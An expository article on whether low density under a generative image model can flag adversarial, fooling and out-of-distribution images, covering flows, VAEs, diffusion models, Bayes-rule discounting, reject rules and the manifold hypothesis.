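# Whether low density p(x) can expose adversarial and out-of-distribution images

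## Classifiers, image densities and inputs made to fool them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Classifiers can be very accurate on images like their training data and still be confidently wrong on images unlike it. One proposed safeguard is to train a second model that estimates how densely real images cluster around the input, and to distrust the label when that density is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work by Bishop in 1994. In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune applied similar reasoning to images built to fool a classifier.

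### Joint, marginal and conditional

Suppose the world contains only four images and two labels, and that someone has worked out how often each image occurs with each label:

| Image x | p(x, cat) | p(x, dog) | p(x) | p(cat given x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Clear photo of a dog | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Blurred animal | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
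| Patch of static | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two columns after the image names hold the joint probability p(x, y), and their eight entries add up to 1. Adding across a row gives the marginal probability p(x), which is how often the image appears, regardless of its label. Dividing a joint entry by the marginal gives the label confidence, p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x). Equivalently, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x).

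The patch of static is the rarest image in the table but has the highest label confidence. This is possible because dividing by p(x) removes all information about how rare the image is. An ordinary classifier learns only the last column of the table, while a model of the joint distribution learns all of it.

### Why a density is not a probability

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), and each value can take 256 levels. The number of possible images is finite, so each could have its own probability. Many models instead treat the values as real numbers. Any exact image then has probability zero, and p(x) becomes a density, meaning probability per unit of volume around x. Integrating it over a region gives a probability. A density can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 there.

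Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so a continuous model can concentrate its density in narrow spikes at those numbers. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the model's likelihood can then grow without limit, even on test images. An earlier version of *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) contained inflated results because the model had learned the 8-bit steps of the pixel values.

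The usual remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every value before training and scoring. Let Q(x) be the model's density integrated over all the noisy versions of a stored image x. Q(x) is an actual probability, and Theis and colleagues show that the log-density, averaged over the noise, is a lower bound on log Q(x). Papers tend to call both numbers a "likelihood", which is harmless as long as the noise is added.

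### How four families of model arrive at p(x)

A network can easily output a positive number for each image, but it is hard to make those numbers integrate to 1 over all possible images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents this integral as the problem that motivates many families of deep generative model. Generative adversarial networks, once the best-known method for generating realistic images, define no explicit density, but four other families supply a p(x) or something close to it.

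**Autoregressive models** predict an image one value at a time. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, go through the pixels row by row, and for each one the network outputs a distribution over its possible values given all the pixels before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Within a pixel, the green value depends on red, and blue depends on both. Each factor is a distribution over 256 levels that sums to 1 by construction, so the product is an exact probability and needs no added noise. PixelCNN, a faster convolutional network from the same paper, is the most relevant model of this family here.

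**Normalizing flows** use an invertible function f that turns an image x into a point z = f(x) with equally many coordinates. The model assumes that z follows a simple distribution, typically a standard Gaussian, and gets the density of x from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f expands a small volume around x. In one dimension, if f doubles lengths near x, it maps an interval of width 0.1 to one of width 0.2. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. An image can therefore have a high density because its z lies near the centre of the Gaussian, or because f expands volume a lot around x.

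The determinant of a general function's Jacobian takes a lot of computation, so *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) builds f from steps whose determinants are easy to compute. In the main step, a network takes half of the values as input, and its outputs rescale and shift the other half. This makes the Jacobian triangular, so the log-determinant is the sum of the logs of its diagonal entries.

**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) assume that a hidden variable z gave rise to each image. A decoder network supplies p(x|z), and the marginal is the integral of p(x|z) p(z) over every possible z, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic network. A second network, the encoder, supplies a guess q(z|x) about which z could have produced x. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the identity

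log p(x) = ELBO + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

where the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a quantity one can estimate, and the KL divergence measures how far the encoder's guess is from the true distribution of z. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). For detecting strange inputs this leaves an ambiguity. A low ELBO can mean that the density is low, or that the encoder, having trained on other images, guesses badly on this one.

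**Diffusion models** learn to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into Gaussian noise. The network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density at each noise level. The likelihood can again be bounded from below, or it can be computed with an ordinary differential equation (ODE) from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020). The ODE carries an image to noise along a smooth, deterministic path. This is a normalizing flow in continuous time, so the image's log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path plus the total log change in volume along it. Song and colleagues call these likelihoods exact, but *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out that they are typically approximate in practice, because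 the network only approximates the score and the solver only approximates the path.

### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of whole images are unwieldy, so the literature divides them by the number of values D:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Fewer bits per dimension means a more likely image. The figure is the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. The small Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on test images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the total is about 10,600 bits, and a typical image has a probability near 2 to the minus 10,600, which is a decimal point followed by roughly 3,190 zeros. These are ordinary pictures of dogs and trucks, so a "low" p(x) can only mean low compared with the scores of other images.

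Small differences in bits per dimension also correspond to large differences in likelihood. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits over the whole image, or a factor of 2^307.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, and its last column is calculated from the one before it. The diffusion figure of 2.35 is the best listed in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025). That paper's own models reach 2.49 and 2.50.

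| Model | Family | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every level equally likely | none | 8.00 | 24,576 |
| Multivariate Gaussian | none | 4.70 | 14,438 |
| Glow, small version | flow | 3.46 | 10,629 |
| Glow, full size | flow | 3.35 | 10,291 |
| PixelCNN | autoregressive | 3.14 | 9,646 |
| Best ODE likelihood in Song and colleagues | diffusion | 2.99 | 9,185 |
| Best listed by Shen and colleagues | diffusion | 2.35 | 7,219 |

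The rows are not perfectly comparable. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that models that fit continuous densities to noisy pixels are at a disadvantage against models that fit the whole numbers directly. The results also depend on whether they come from a bound or an ODE. For an earlier diffusion model, the published bounds were 3.70 and 3.75 bits per dimension, depending on the training objective, while Song and colleagues got 3.28 through the ODE.

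A low average number of bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 is good evidence about how a model treats CIFAR-10 images, but rather poor evidence about where it puts the rest of its probability. Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images, or a bound on it or a close stand-in, and the objective includes no other images. The only general pressure to keep density low elsewhere is that the density has to integrate to 1. Theis and colleagues show how weak this pressure can be with a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Nearly all of its samples are noise, yet its log-likelihood on any real image is at most log 100, or 6.6 bits, below the excellent model's. For a CIFAR-10 image that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to show up in the table.

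### Three kinds of troublesome input

An *adversarially perturbed image* starts as a real image. The attacker changes each colour value by at most some small amount ε, choosing the changes so that the classifier gets the label wrong. One of the simplest recipes, the fast gradient sign method, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where L is the loss that the classifier's training tried to reduce. The sign of the gradient shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss worse. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a change of about 3% that people can barely see. Random changes of the same size did far less damage to accuracy, so what hurts the classifier is mostly the direction of the change.

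A *fooling image* has no recognizable content and may look like static or an abstract pattern, but the classifier still assigns it a label with high confidence. Unlike a perturbed photo of a dog, which still shows a dog, a fooling image has no correct label. Both are *contrived images*, meaning someone constructed them to make a classifier fail.

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different source than the training data, and it need not involve an attacker. Nalisnick and colleagues mention earlier work in which just rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict another digit with high confidence. The most important cases below are ordinary images from a different dataset, such as a house number shown to a model trained only on images of animals and vehicles.

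Each of these inputs differs from the training data in a different way. To detect a perturbed photograph, a density model has to react to shifts of a few brightness levels in a picture that otherwise belongs with the training data. A fooling image may differ from every photograph in nearly every respect, and if real images occupy only a thin region of pixel space (the "data manifold"), one would expect it to lie far outside that region. The house number is a natural photograph that differs from the training images only in its subject. Success at detecting one kind of input is therefore weak evidence of success with the others.

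### Datasets and a measure of detection

Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- **MNIST**: handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes.
- **FashionMNIST**: items of clothing in the same format and numbers, meant as a harder replacement for MNIST.
- **CIFAR-10**: 32 by 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
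- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers): colour photographs of house-number digits, also 32 by 32.
- **ImageNet**: a much more varied collection of photographs, which density researchers often shrink to 32 by 32 or 64 by 64.

Because the image sizes match, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can score an SVHN image without adjustment, and one trained on FashionMNIST can score an MNIST digit.

Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspect than a random in-distribution one. Suppose a detector uses bits per dimension as its suspicion score, three normal images score 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7, and two OOD images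 score 3.6 and 4.1. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector systematically ranks normal images as more suspect than OOD ones.

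## The argument from low density, and what p(x) does to the joint probability

### The fooling images of 2014

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that would make a trained classifier as confident as possible. They had hoped the images would be recognizable, but most were not.

The attack targeted two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classifies MNIST digits with a 0.94% error rate. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to choose among 1,000 labels, and its top prediction is wrong 42.6% of the time. An evolutionary algorithm stores the image with the highest confidence found so far for each label. At every step, it mutates a randomly chosen stored image and runs the result through the classifier. The mutant replaces the stored image for any label on which it gets higher confidence. Confidence is the only criterion,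 so looking like a real object helps an image only if it raises the confidence.

The algorithm represented images in two ways. With the direct encoding, it started from random noise and mutated each pixel value separately, which produced images that look like static. With the indirect encoding, it evolved a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The network used functions such as sines and Gaussians, which gave the images repetition and symmetry. The indirect encoding can produce recognizable images, as visitors to the website PicBreeder had already shown by using it to breed them.

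| Classifier | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | noise-like | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | regular pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | noise-like | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | regular pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Evolving noise-like images was much less successful against the ImageNet network, but it still produced images that reached 99% probability for 45 of the 1,000 labels. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, they repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen label, stopping at 99.99%. These images were also mostly unrecognizable.

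Label confidence alone would not catch the regular patterns. The ImageNet network's confidence on them was 88.11%, close to its median of 86.7% on real validation photographs that it labelled correctly and far above its median of 33.7% on those it labelled wrongly.

Many of the images also received the same label from networks that were not used to evolve them. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved against one of them. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet, which has a different design, on 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet. Even when the confidence of three networks was averaged, evolution still reached an average of 90% for 231 labels.

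Nguyen and colleagues then tried retraining. They added a "fooling images" class to the MNIST network's ten digits, filled it with regular patterns that had fooled the network, trained a new network, and evolved new images against that one. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, by which point the extra class held about a quarter of the training images. Newly evolved images still fooled the last network with a median confidence of 99.15%. But on ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the extra class, so it had probably learned the general style of the pattern generator.

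### The explanation and the proposal

In the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favour, a network that models only p(y|x) divides all of pixel space among its labels. Real images fill very little of that space, so the region assigned to "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside the region can get very high confidence without being near a real starfish. It only needs features that separate starfish from the other labels, such as the orange of the animal and the blue of water in the evolved starfish image.

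A model of the joint density p(x, y) also gives p(x). Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model "may be more difficult to fool" because a fooling image would have a low p(x), and one could then discount the model's confidence in its label. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to datasets like ImageNet.

Density thresholds predate 2014. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) identifies novel inputs as an important source of error for networks in routine use. It describes a quantitative way to assess novelty and demonstrates it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe Bishop's approach as a cut-off λ, where an input counts as an outlier if p(x) ≤ λ. The cut-off might be set so that 95% of the probability lies where p(x) > λ.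 At about the same time as Bishop, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* cited a 1977 paper by Aitchison, Habbema and Kay for thresholds of this kind. The new element in 2014 was the target, images that someone had optimized against the classifier.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Contrived images lie off the data manifold.
2. The true density of real images is low there.
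3. The p(x) of a trained model tracks the true density, so it is low there too.
4. A low p(x) is a reason to doubt the label.

The first three claims are about images and trained models, so testing them requires measurements. Nguyen and colleagues illustrated the first with a schematic drawing and did not measure any densities. The fourth would need justification even if we knew the true p(x), and it can be examined with probability theory alone.

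### The marginal cancels

The joint density is the label confidence times p(x), so a contrived image with a low p(x) has a low joint density with every label.

A classifier, however, compares labels for one image at a time. For the patch of static in the four-image example, it compares 0.0099 for "cat" with 0.0001 for "dog", a ratio of 99 to 1. If static were a million times rarer, both numbers would be a million times smaller and the ratio would still be 99 to 1. In general,

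p(y|x) = p(x, y) / Σ p(x, y′) = p(y|x) p(x) / ( p(x) · Σ p(y′|x) )

where the sums run over all labels y′. The factor p(x) appears above and below the line and cancels. A joint model that someone uses only to pick labels therefore gets no protection from its low p(x). It might still be harder to fool, because learning p(x|y) for every label could lead to better label probabilities than training a plain classifier does. That is an empirical question about generative classifiers, and the size of the marginal does not enter into it.

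Would it help to reject an image when the joint density itself is low? For a model's own top label this is almost the same as thresholding p(x). With C labels whose probabilities add up to 1, the largest is at least 1/C, so

log₂ p(x) − log₂ C ≤ log₂ p(x, y\*) ≤ log₂ p(x)

where y\* is the top label. For ten classes log₂ C is 3.32 bits, compared with about 10,600 bits for a typical CIFAR-10 image under the small Glow model. Spread over 3,072 colour values, 3.32 bits is 0.001 bits per dimension. Even with 1,000 labels the bound is only 10 bits. The two rules can rank a pair of images differently only if their log-densities are closer together than that.

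When the two rankings differ, the joint density wrongly favours the fooling image. A label confidence of 99.99% lowers the fooling image's log joint density by only 0.00014 bits, while a confidence of 50% lowers that of a real but ambiguous photograph by one bit.

The bound requires the label and the density to come from the same model. If a plain classifier supplies the label and a separate joint model scores it, the joint model may assign that label a tiny p(y|x), which can lower the joint density by any number of bits. Such a drop could be a useful warning, but it reflects disagreement between the models about the label and would be equally large for a common image.

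### Where the doubt could come from

A simple argument supports the fourth premise without using the joint density. Training penalizes a classifier's mistakes on the training images. Few or no training images come from regions where p(x) is low, so the classifier's p(y|x) there is an extrapolation and may differ considerably from the true p(y|x).

This is correct, but it doesn't yet justify rejecting any images. Suppose every input is drawn from p(x), and the density cut-off is set so that 1% of inputs fall below it. Even if the classifier mislabels all of those, they add at most one percentage point to its error rate. Low-density images become a serious problem only if they appear more often than p(x) implies, which would mean that some inputs come from another source.

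So let a fraction π of inputs come from another source, whose density is u(x), and the rest from the distribution of the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular image belongs with the training data:

P(in-distribution | x) = (1−π) p(x) / ( (1−π) p(x) + π u(x) )

If images from the other source have no correct label, then label y is right only when the image is in-distribution and y is the right label for it. The probability of that is

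P(in-distribution | x) · p(y|x)

This product is the discount that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind, with what their version lacked added. For example, suppose π is 1% and the other source is 100 times as dense at x as the training distribution. Then P(in-distribution | x) is 0.99 / (0.99 + 1.00), or about 0.50, and a label confidence of 99.99% falls to about 50%.

Smyth used the same construction in the early 1990s to monitor the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, which track spacecraft. A neural network distinguished normal operation from three known faults, and Smyth added an "unknown" state with a flat density over a bounded range of sensor features. In a test on a 34-metre antenna in California, the system raised what looked like false alarms between the eighth and tenth minutes, but inspection showed that the sensor data contained large transients of unknown origin. The network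 without the density model had classified this data as one of the known faults.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, use a slightly different formula. They want probabilities that still add up to 1 over the C labels, so they spread the probability of an outside image evenly among them:

P(y|x) = P(in | x) · p(y|x) + (1 − P(in | x)) / C

In the example above, with ten labels, the 99.99% becomes about 55% instead of 50%. As u(x) comes to dominate, the confidence falls towards 1/C rather than zero. Neither formula changes the order of the labels, so only the confidence in the top label goes down.

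### Only the ratio counts

Dividing the numerator and denominator by (1−π) p(x) gives

P(in-distribution | x) = 1 / ( 1 + (π / (1−π)) · u(x) / p(x) )

The image affects the result only through the ratio u(x)/p(x). A low p(x) is therefore not evidence that an image comes from outside if u(x) is lower still, and a high p(x) is not evidence that it comes from inside if u(x) is much higher. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on choosing between two known distributions, a cut-off on this ratio catches the largest possible share of outside images for any given false alarm rate. A detector that uses only p(x) has to rank images correctly without u(x).

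Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking images by p(x) gives the best possible AUROC when the outside images are uniformly distributed, so that their density u(x) is constant. Uniformity is not necessary, since ranking by p(x) would still be optimal if, for instance, u(x) were proportional to the square root of p(x). But u(x) must at least be equal for any two images with equal p(x), and there is no obvious reason why house numbers or evolved patterns would meet this condition.

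Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, had already pointed out that thresholding the density amounts to assuming that novelties are uniformly distributed, and that it can perform arbitrarily badly when they are far from uniform and overlap with the normal data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the same fact in terms of training. An ideal density model ranks images exactly as an ideal classifier trained to tell the training data from uniform noise would. They see little reason to expect such a classifier to have learned much about photographs of other things. This seems right, because telling photographs from static is easy and requires almost no knowledge of what the photographs show.

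### The rule in numbers

The uniform distribution gives every 32 by 32 colour image 8 bits per dimension, or a probability of 2^−24,576. An image that scores 5 bits per dimension under a model of CIFAR-10 takes 15,360 bits in total, while a typical CIFAR-10 image takes 10,629, at 3.46 bits per dimension. The first image is 2^4,731 times less likely than the typical one, so any sensible density threshold would reject it.

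With a uniform alternative, however, Bayes' rule does not discount the label. The training distribution assigns the image a probability 2^9,216 times higher than the uniform one does. Even if only one input in a million came from the training distribution, that prior would offset only 20 of those 9,216 bits.

Counting images makes the result less surprising. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^15,360 images can have a probability of 2^−15,360 or more, which corresponds to 5 bits per dimension or fewer. There are 2^24,576 possible images, so the chance that a uniform draw hits one of these is at most 2^−9,216. A uniform source produces static, so it almost certainly didn't make an image with enough structure to score 5 bits per dimension. The training distribution then comes out as the more likely source because no better explanation is available.

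Suppose instead that u(x) is a broad model of pictures, including drawings, textures and computer-generated patterns. The table compares the two alternatives, using scores for the broad model that are invented for illustration.

| Image | Bits per dimension under p | Under a broad u | log₂(p/u), uniform u | log₂(p/u), broad u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical CIFAR-10 photo | 3.46 | 3.60 | +13,947 | +430 |
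| Odd image | 5.00 | 4.50 | +9,216 | −1,536 |
| Smooth image of another kind | 3.20 | 3.10 | +14,746 | −307 |

A positive number in the last two columns favours the training distribution. All three images keep their full label confidence with the uniform alternative, but with the broad one, only the typical photo does, and the other two lose practically all of theirs. The last row is a problem for the 2014 argument because that image is *more* likely under p(x) than a typical CIFAR-10 photo, so no rule that rejects only low densities could reject it while keeping the photo.

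The prior π has little effect at this scale. The log-ratios run to hundreds or thousands of bits, while a prior of 1% contributes only 6.6, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of u(x). Log-ratios this large also put P(in-distribution | x) extremely close to 0 or 1 in almost every case, so the discount is rarely partial. These probabilities are only as reliable as the two models, and an error of 0.1 bits per dimension in either model could reverse the result in the last row.

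The example also shows that the uniform assumption makes p(x) the right quantity for ranking images but does little to justify the position of a threshold. Defending a cut-off of 5 bits per dimension on the grounds that an image at that point is more likely to be an outside one would require prior odds of 2^9,216 to 1 in favour of the outside source. One can avoid this by choosing the cut-off that gives a fixed false-alarm rate, say 5% of normal images. The optimality result then applies again, but it guarantees the best possible detection only for uniform noise. The guarantee also depends on how the pixels are encoded, since a distribution that is uniform in one encoding is generally not uniform in another.

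### When to reject

A lower confidence does nothing by itself until someone decides what to do with it. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, work out the best policy for a system that may either give a label or decline to. Call the expected loss of the best label r(x). If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, r(x) is one minus the top label's confidence. The optimal rule is to reject when

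r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · (π / (1−π)) · u(x)/p(x) > ε₁

where ε₁ is the cost of rejecting an in-distribution image, ε₂ the cost of labelling an outside one, and ε₃ the cost of rejecting an outside one. Let ε₁ be 0.2, ε₂ be 1, ε₃ be 0 and π be 1%. A fooling image with a label confidence of 99.99% then gets rejected once u(x) is about 20 times p(x). A photograph with a confidence of 75% gets rejected at any density, because 0.25 already exceeds 0.2.

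This rule adds two terms, whereas the discounted confidence multiplies two, but they are closely related. If rejecting any image incurs the same loss t, and labelling an out-of-distribution image incurs the same loss as a wrong label, Franc and colleagues' rule reduces to rejecting whenever P(in-distribution | x) · p(y|x) is below 1 − t.

Neither the density ratio nor r(x) can replace the other. On synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required a detector to accept at least 70% of normal inputs and at most 20% of out-of-distribution ones. The density ratio alone met this requirement, with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted normal inputs. Combining it with r(x) reduced the error rate to 13.3%, while r(x) alone could not meet the requirement.

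Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form. The optimal system gives the ordinary classifier's top label for any image it accepts, but it may reject an image whose label confidence is close to 1 if the density ratio is bad enough. They also show that label confidence can be useless as a warning when the outside images belong to a class missing from the training data. Suppose that, of all images that look like x, 90% show a fox, 9% a cat and 1% a dog, and that the classifier has only ever seen cats and dogs. The correct p(cat|x) for this classifier is 9/10, the same as if foxes did not exist, because normalizing over the known labels removes the fox's share of the probability, just as it removes p(x).

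### Choosing the other source

All of this requires a u(x), but nobody has a sample of the images that will cause trouble in future. Smyth called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed". He still defended choosing one, arguing that picking a threshold directly is no easier and that an explicit u(x) and π at least produce the threshold automatically.

Sometimes the inputs themselves can supply the ratio. Scott and Blanchard assume that the user has a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, some normal and some novel. If h(x) is the density of the whole batch, then

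h(x)/p(x) = (1−π) + π · u(x)/p(x)

which rises and falls with u(x)/p(x). A classifier that learns to separate the batch from the training data therefore learns the optimal ranking, and needs to know neither u(x) nor π. This works even for novelties in places where p(x) is high, because the batch is more crowded there than it should be. But there have to be enough of them. A single fooling image that arrives on its own in such a place looks normal.

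The retraining experiments of 2014 also fit this framework. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier with one extra class for outside images gives each ordinary label the probability P(in-distribution | x) · p(y|x). Nguyen and colleagues were in effect fitting this product when they added a "fooling images" class, with their earlier fooling images as u(x). On ImageNet, that u(x) seems to have covered the whole style of the pattern generator, and new patterns from the same generator mostly failed to fool the retrained network. On MNIST, evolution still found patterns that the network classified as digits after each retraining. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterns are harder to tell apart from digits than from photographs.

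An attacker is a harder case than any fixed u(x), because attackers can choose their images after seeing the rule. The evolutionary search of 2014 maximized label confidence without accounting for p(x). A later search could maximize the discounted confidence instead, which would steer it towards mislabelled images that also have a high p(x)/u(x).

Meinke and Hein ran a search of this kind. They started from images of uniform noise, which should be easy to detect, and looked nearby for the image that each detector was most confident was a normal input. Every detector they compared with their own failed on at least one dataset. Their own method had a proven limit on its confidence throughout the region they searched. To get that limit, they modelled p(x) and u(x) as mixtures of Gaussians. Their proof that confidence falls to 1/C far from the training data requires every Gaussian in u(x) to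 be wider than every one in p(x), so that p(x)/u(x) falls toward zero far from the data. They avoided flows and variational autoencoders, which fit images much better, because there is no direct way to control the likelihood these models assign far from their training data.

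## Whether contrived images lie off the data manifold

The argument from low density starts from the claim that real images fill only a thin region of pixel space and that contrived images lie outside it. The first part of this claim is a version of the manifold hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that data with D values per item lie on an unknown smooth surface (a submanifold) of dimension d, where d is smaller than D.

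*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments for the manifold hypothesis. Sampling uniformly from pixel space practically never produces a natural image, but a slight deformation of a natural image can always produce another. Standard methods for estimating an arbitrary distribution need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, yet generative models succeed on images. Direct estimates also put the dimension of image datasets orders of magnitude below that number. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates about 20 dimensions, out of 3,072, for the photographs in a single CIFAR-10 class.

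All of this is evidence of low-dimensional structure, but images need not lie exactly on one smooth surface to have such structure. Looser versions of the hypothesis let the dimension vary from place to place, or put most of the probability near the surface rather than all of it exactly on it. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) reports that an image's probability and the local number of dimensions both vary considerably with the image's content, which fits the looser versions better.

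### Three meanings of "off the manifold"

People use the phrase for at least three different claims about an image:

- It is far from every training image.
- It is outside the support of the true distribution, so real images never occur there.
- It is inside the support, but in a part where the density is low.

Distance from the training images is a poor guide to whether an image lies off the data manifold or has low density. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 random data points from a sphere of radius 1 in a 500-dimensional test problem, and even the closest pair were 1.25 apart. A new, normal data point is therefore far from all the old ones. But a perturbed copy of a training image is very close to the original. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels moves the image 8 × √3,072, or 443 levels, while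 two photographs that differ by 60 levels in every value are about 3,300 apart.

Taken literally, the manifold hypothesis places the data on a lower-dimensional surface, which has zero volume. Almost any change to an image therefore moves it off that surface and outside the support, even random noise too faint to see.

If the manifold hypothesis is literally true, there is also no density p(x) in pixel space to threshold. If all the data lie on a curve in a plane, for example, one can define probability per unit length along the curve, but an ordinary density is probability per unit area, and the curve has no area. Integrating any ordinary density over the curve gives zero, although the curve holds all the probability. To get a density in pixel space, one has to spread the data out by adding noise, and the density at a contrived image then depends on how much noise is added.

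### A surface with noise around it

Suppose real images are points on a smooth surface, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each value, and suppose the density is the same everywhere along the surface. Moving an image by δ at right angles to the surface lowers its log-density, on average, by

‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

If δ changes each of 3,072 values by 8 levels, then ‖δ‖² is 3,072 × 64 = 196,608. The log-density falls by 98,304 nats (a nat is the natural-log unit, equal to 1.44 bits) if the noise is one grey level, and by 1,536 nats if it is 8 levels. The table adds some other changes, assuming the surface has 20 dimensions.

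| Change to the image | Fall in nats, σ = 1 | Fall in nats, σ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 levels per value, at right angles to the surface | 98,304 | 1,536 |
| 8 levels per value, random signs | 97,664 | 1,526 |
| 1 level per value, at right angles to the surface | 1,536 | 24 |
| Any change along the surface | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the noise alone makes the log-density of real images vary with a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so a fall of 1,536 nats would stand out clearly but a fall of 24 would not. A fall is harder to detect in practice, because the density of real images also varies along the surface. If the log-density of plain photographs is higher than that of busy ones by more than 1,536 nats (0.72 bits per dimension), a perturbed plain photograph can still have a higher density than an untouched busy one.

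The row for random signs is the hardest to reconcile with the low-density argument. A random change has only 20/3,072 of its squared length along the surface, so it lowers the density nearly as much as a change with no component along the surface. But *PixelDefend* found that random noise of this size does far less damage to a classifier than an adversarial change does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why with a linear model. If the model has n weights of average size m, a change of ε per value that matches the sign of every weight moves the output by εmn. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the typical movement grows with √n instead of n, which makes it roughly 55 times smaller for 3,072 values.

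In this model, the change in p(x) depends mainly on how much an image is altered, so a density threshold that catches perturbed images would also reject photographs that are merely grainy.

### Perturbed images near a known surface

Nobody knows the true data manifold for photographs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore built a dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, rotating, shearing and scaling the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could search for the point on the manifold closest to any perturbed image.

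The point on the surface closest to a perturbed image was almost always the original image, and the distance between them was almost exactly the size of the perturbation. The perturbed images had therefore left the surface at nearly a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, by approximating the surface around each image with the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. Earlier work had reported that perturbed images have low probability, but Stutz and colleagues argue that the probability is zero, because perturbations change many background pixels that never vary in these datasets.

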